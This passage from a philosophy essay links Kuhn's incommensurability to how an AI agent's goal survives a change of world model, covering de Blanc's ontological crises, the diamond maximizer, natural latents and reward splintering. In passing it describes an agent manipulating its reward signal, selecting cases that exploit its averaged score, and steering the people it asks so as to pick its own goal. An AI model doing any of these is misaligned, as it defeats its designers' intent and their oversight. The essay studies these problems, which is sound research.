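Developmental psychologists have also claimed that young children's concepts are incommensurable with adults'. *Incommensurability in cognitive guise* (Khalidi, 1998) examines their evidence and proposes other interpretations. Even if the psychologists are right, a process every child goes through cannot be what sets scientific revolutions apart.

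Bird's account therefore answers the charge of demarcation no better than the late thesis does, but it answers the charge of idleness better. If trained habits make some evidence look irrelevant, we can expect outsiders to propose solutions that insiders miss, and insiders to be slow to accept them. Historians can check this, and it would matter to anyone who has to judge a dispute between fields.

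### Whether the residue is still Kuhn's

The account can reasonably be called Kuhnian if we go by *Structure*. Kuhn regarded exemplars as the book's most novel idea, and its version of incommensurability included a lack of shared standards. Bird points out that the first edition uses "incommensurable" and "incommensurability" only nine times, but uses "paradigm" hundreds of times.

Prelević's complaint about the lack of good historical examples also applies to the return to exemplars. Bird concedes part of it, saying that Kuhn did not describe disputes such as the one between Proust and Berthollet in enough detail to show that they involved more than disagreement. He would like historians to identify episodes of failed understanding without assuming what caused them, and psychologists to then look for the causes.

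Kuhn's late thesis differs from Bird's because untranslatability is a relation between two lexicons. The relation Bird describes holds between people or communities, may run in only one direction, and can occur even where every sentence has a translation. Calling it "taxonomic" would be a mistake, since the physicians who dismissed Marshall already had a category for diseases that bacteria cause.

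## Carrying a goal from one world model to another

Physicians who accepted Marshall's bacterium as a cause of ulcers could keep their aim of curing ulcers, because "ulcer" still applied to the same patients. A goal is harder to keep when its main term comes to apply to different things. An astronomer who had promised a patron tables for all the planets and then became a Copernican would have had to decide whether the tables should still include the Moon. Artificial intelligence researchers study a general form of this problem, in which an agent has a goal that refers to the contents of its world model and then adopts a different model. Those contents are the objects, kinds and regularities the agent uses to represent and predict its surroundings.

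Kuhn hardly appears in this research. In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) asks whether incommensurability can be measured by how hard it is to map one world model's representations onto another's, but leaves the question open and focuses on people who understand the same events differently. Researchers have devised methods for moving goals or concepts between models but did not apply them to crossing kinds, so we can only infer what those methods imply for Kuhn's thesis.

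### How a goal loses its object

In the standard treatment from economics and game theory, a world model includes a rule for how the agent's actions change the state of the world (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). The agent also has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. The states that make up a course of events come from the model, so a new model can leave the utility function with nothing to apply to. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on the movement of atoms, but in a quantum model atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and the model may not include them at all.

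One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, maximises the numbers that arrive in a reward channel. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the agent revises its beliefs about what causes what, but utility remains a variable the agent can plausibly always observe. De Blanc found such rewards unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the agent may manipulate a signal that only stands for those effects.

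Keeping the old model is no safer. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia-style article that develops the example, describes a hypothetical agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. Given evidence for quantum physics, this agent would conclude that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, was simulating quantum physics and controlling what its webcam showed. It would then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe that contained the computer.

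A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and adjust its goal to match. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody has a candidate formula for it. De Blanc had already proposed one, but only for small, simple models.

### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc considered models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on that state. For each action x, the matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. The matrix A gives the probability of each signal in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

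The agent has a utility function U for the old states and needs one for the new states. De Blanc's solution is a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then an average:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U(r),

where r runs over the old states and φ(r | s) is the probability that φ gives to r when the agent is in s.

To choose φ, de Blanc required that it depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should nearly do so. He therefore added a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be a true inverse, and looked for the pair that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible. To predict the result of an action in the new model, for example,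 one can translate the starting state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate it back. The best pair minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and it grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. The first and third terms compare predictions about states, and the other two compare predictions about signals. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each signal term, which makes the matrices the wrong size. The version above follows his description.)

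De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. The agent can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The table shows the best map from ten runs, with its scores for the right-end goal and for a goal de Blanc did not consider, standing in the second of the four squares.

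| Square in the new model | Corresponding old square | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly, because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. A goal about one of the three middle squares carries over less reliably, because they all look the same. De Blanc remarked that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting information. This is true of most squares, but an agent that starts in the new middle square has only a 0.276 chance of returning to it after both translations.

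De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and possible actions. A better algorithm might remove some of these practical limits, but crossing kinds also cause a problem with the average itself.

### A goal on crossing kinds

Suppose the northern miners build a machine to collect ore. Their two kinds are greystone {A, B} and everything else {C, D}. They give the machine a goal that scores each piece of greystone 1 and any other piece 0. The machine then adopts the southern model, which has only the kinds {A}, {B, C} and {D}. Greystone and redstone {B, C} overlap, but neither contains the other, so this is a small example of the cross-classification that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain taxonomic incommensurability.

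A is always greystone and D never is, so the machine can go on scoring them at 1 and 0. If 30 per cent of the redstone that miners have dug up so far was B, the averaged score for a piece of redstone is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

This is a good estimate for ten pieces drawn from the usual mixture, which score 3 in total and include three pieces of B on average. But suppose the machine finds a process that makes redstone easily and yields only C. Ten pieces from this process also score 3, although they are worth 0 under the old goal. If the alternative was to collect two pieces of A, worth 2, the machine will choose the process and end up with nothing the miners wanted.

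The 30 per cent figure was accurate for the conditions in which people measured it, but the machine then changed those conditions. *Reward splintering for AI design*, an essay on extending goals beyond the situations in which an AI system learned them, warns more generally that the system's own choices can separate features that used to occur together. It suggests that the system should be extra cautious in such cases.

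Changing redstone's score would not solve the problem. If redstone scores s, the machine undervalues each piece of B by 1 − s and overvalues each piece of C by s, and these two errors always add up to 1. De Blanc's method would derive φ from the structure of the models and might not produce 0.3, but any φ gives redstone a single score. The goal carries over exactly only if the new model distinguishes B from C. The machine can then score A and B at 1 and C and D at 0, without averaging.

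### Lost detail

The failure looks like an effect of incommensurability, but it has a simpler cause. A goal carries over exactly if and only if it gives the same score to everything within each kind of the new model. The table applies this condition to the goal of collecting greystone:

| Kinds in the new model | Do they cross the old kinds? | Does the goal carry over exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B, C}, {D} | Yes | No |
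| {A, B, C, D} | No | No |
| {A}, {B}, {C, D} | No | Yes |
| {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | No | Yes |

In the second row, the new model has a single kind that contains both of the old ones. No kinds cross, but the goal is lost because the new model no longer distinguishes greystone. Kinds can also cross without affecting a goal. If both communities treat salt as a separate kind, a goal of collecting salt carries over exactly, however much the kinds of ore cross.

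The machine has lost detail, which the common refinement restores by separating A, B, C and D. Kuhn's bar on importing terms doesn't prevent this, because the machine can base its predictions on redstone and use a labelled term, "greystone in the northerners' sense", only to add up its score.

*Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems need to share people's concepts before they can share their values. It says that when concepts "cut across the same conceptual space in different ways", it is impossible to agree on concepts, let alone values. This looks too strong, because the northern and southern miners can agree about what greystone is, and even about how much each community wants it, once someone has learned to tell the four ores apart.

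Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues (2023) argue more carefully in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, showing that a system that infers people's values from their actions can go systematically wrong if it ignores the concepts they are using. For instance, a southern observer who saw a northern miner pick up some pieces of redstone and leave others might infer that he only mildly likes redstone. Rane and colleagues propose that the system infer a person's concepts and values together. In their experiments, people who watched an agent act also took account of the concepts it might be using. An observer who looks for a mismatch in concepts can therefore often correct the mistakes it causes.

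### When a new model must keep a distinction

People who give an agent a goal want to know in advance whether the agent's later world models will keep the detail the goal depends on. Agreement about observations does not guarantee this. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that a person and a neural network could make very similar predictions about text or images, yet there might be no faithful way to map the contents of one model onto the other, though it treats this as unlikely. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that a mapping must exist in some circumstances.

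They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same environment. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. The result concerns two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and relies on these conditions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things.
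- **Mediation.** A latent variable Λ explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough to work out the latent variable, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because each sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

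If the agents agree on the observables and both use latents that mediate, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. The argument is short:

1. Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Both X₁ and X₂ carry the information in it, by redundancy.
2. Bob's latent accounts for all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, by mediation. It therefore determines Alice's.
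3. Now suppose only that Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which trivially explains what X₁ and X₂ have in common, or he could use X₂.
4. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is redundancy. Since it mediates too, it is natural.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the result to check whether a concept is likely to carry over into "future paradigms". They mention Quine's point that models with the same predictions can have different internal structures, but they don't mention Kuhn.

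The first two steps also apply to goals on crossing kinds. Suppose the miners break each block of ore in two and send the halves to different assayers, who can each recognise all four ores. Either half shows whether the block was greystone, so "greystone" is redundant. By step 2, any model that fully explains why the halves match must determine which blocks are greystone. The southern model does not fully explain the match. If an assayer knows only that a block is redstone and then finds B in one half, he learns that the other half is B too, which the model cannot account for. The southerners would have to separate B from C to explain the match, and the goal would then carry over.

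So if a goal depends on something that shows up in two places, and a new model explains everything those places have in common, that thing can still be identified in the new model, even if its classification crosses the old one. The miners need to agree only about the two halves, so they may still disagree about what acid does to B. This should substantially reassure anyone who fears that a change of theory could make an old goal impossible to state. But if no test on either half separates B from C, the theorem guarantees nothing. Natural latents do not always exist, and even when one does, the agents still have to find out which of their words refer to it.

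The guarantee also weakens when the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this. The two batches usually give the same answer. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. An agent that could choose its coins might choose exactly those, just as the mining machine chose a process that yields only C, so a small average error gives little protection against an agent that can select its cases.

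### Criteria that come apart

Even an agent that loses no detail may not know how to continue with its goal. Greystone is grey, and the northern miners expected all of it to resist acid. Suppose they wanted it for both properties and never asked which mattered more, because the two seemed to go together. The machine now learns that B dissolves in acid and discovers a fifth ore, E, which is not grey but resists acid.

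| Ore | Grey? | Resists acid? | Score if greyness mattered | Score if resistance mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| C | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| E | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |

The machine can tell all five ores apart and has all the relevant information about them, so a finer classification won't help. If the original goal was a list that assigned 1 to A and B, the machine can apply it to the first four ores, but the list gives no value for E. If the goal was to collect greystone for what made it valuable, someone has to choose between the last two columns. That is a choice about what to value, and a mapping between the models can't settle it.

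*Reward splintering for AI design* argues that most of the words in which people state goals, including "happiness", stand for bundles of features that happen to go together. In its example, people click a button to say that they are happy with an AI system. At first, clicking and smiling coincide. Later, some people smile and leave without clicking, while others are bored and click at random. The system can then continue its goal in at least two ways that fit all its earlier data. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, who researches such cases, compares them with the disappearance of the ether from physics. Older results that relied on the ether still had value, but physicists had to extend them into a new framework.

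An agent may have to decide how to carry over its goal even when it loses no concept. Once an agent that makes diamonds learns about neutrons, it can ask whether carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, should count toward its goal. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 both lie entirely within the old kind "carbon", so the new terms only subdivide it and the no-overlap principle holds, but the agent still has to choose. Arbital compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains resemble human ones but have smaller frontal cortexes and do not support complex language. Criteria that used to pick out the same things can therefore give different answers even after ordinary conceptual revision, so this problem is not specific to Kuhn's thesis.

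Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should value Y as they valued X. Someone who valued warmth should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The rule works well when one thing in the new model corresponds to X. In a harder case from the article, people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing. They might decide that there are two valuable kinds of heat, or come to feel differently about one of them. Consistency doesn't settle such questions because, as the article says of warmth in general, an agent that values the motion of particles and an agent that has stopped caring about warmth can both be consistent.

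An agent can sometimes avoid the choice. The mining machine could collect only A, which scores 1 on both readings. *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends this kind of conservatism, and also suggests that the system estimate how much the candidate goals conflict by comparing the results of pursuing each one separately with the results of pursuing a mixture. But if A is rare, a cautious machine will collect little. And when the category is "person" or "happy", an agent that leaves out the doubtful cases may sacrifice them to its other goals.

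The agent could also ask the people who gave it the goal. Arbital prefers this to averaging over the possible meanings, especially when those meanings would lead the agent to act differently. The miners may never have thought about E, but they can decide now. This works best while the agent cannot steer the answer. *Reward splintering for AI design* notes that a capable system might foresee which goal each question would produce, and it would then be close to choosing its own goal and having people approve it.

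### What shared reference settles

Scheffler and Martin showed that people can disagree about the same objects even when they mean different things by their words. Shared reference helps an agent with a goal in a similar way. The machine can keep track of individual stones when its model changes and find out which ones the northern miners called greystone. Without shared reference, it could not begin to compare the old goal with the new kinds.

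But identifying the stones does not show which grouping of them the miners valued. Suppose they had set the goal by giving the machine ten samples, seven of A and three of B, and telling it to collect more of the same kind. After it adopts the southern model, it could take "the same kind" in several ways:

- the old kind to which all the samples belonged, which is A and B;
- every new kind that includes at least one of the samples, which adds C;
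- the new kind to which most of the samples belong, which is A alone.

The last reading follows Kripke's requirement that most of the original sample belong to one kind. The samples are the same on all three readings, but ten pieces of C are worth 10 on the second reading and nothing on the others. If the miners had also given a description, such as "grey stone that resists acid", it would be another way of fixing the reference and might pick out different stones again, as happened with the Ptolemaic "planet".

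A commenter on *Ontology identification problem* objects that the difficulty arises only because, in the diamond example, designers write a goal directly into one particular model. An agent could instead learn from experience what a word refers to, and use the same method to revise that belief along with its others when its physics changes. This is a good objection in the case of the agent that could only imagine classical atoms, since an agent that had learned "diamond" from examples could find diamonds again in a quantum world. But an agent that learns from people's use of a word can only recover distinctions they have already drawn in using it. If jewellers have never had to decide whether a stone made of carbon-14 is a diamond, the agent can't learn from their past use of the word whether to make one.
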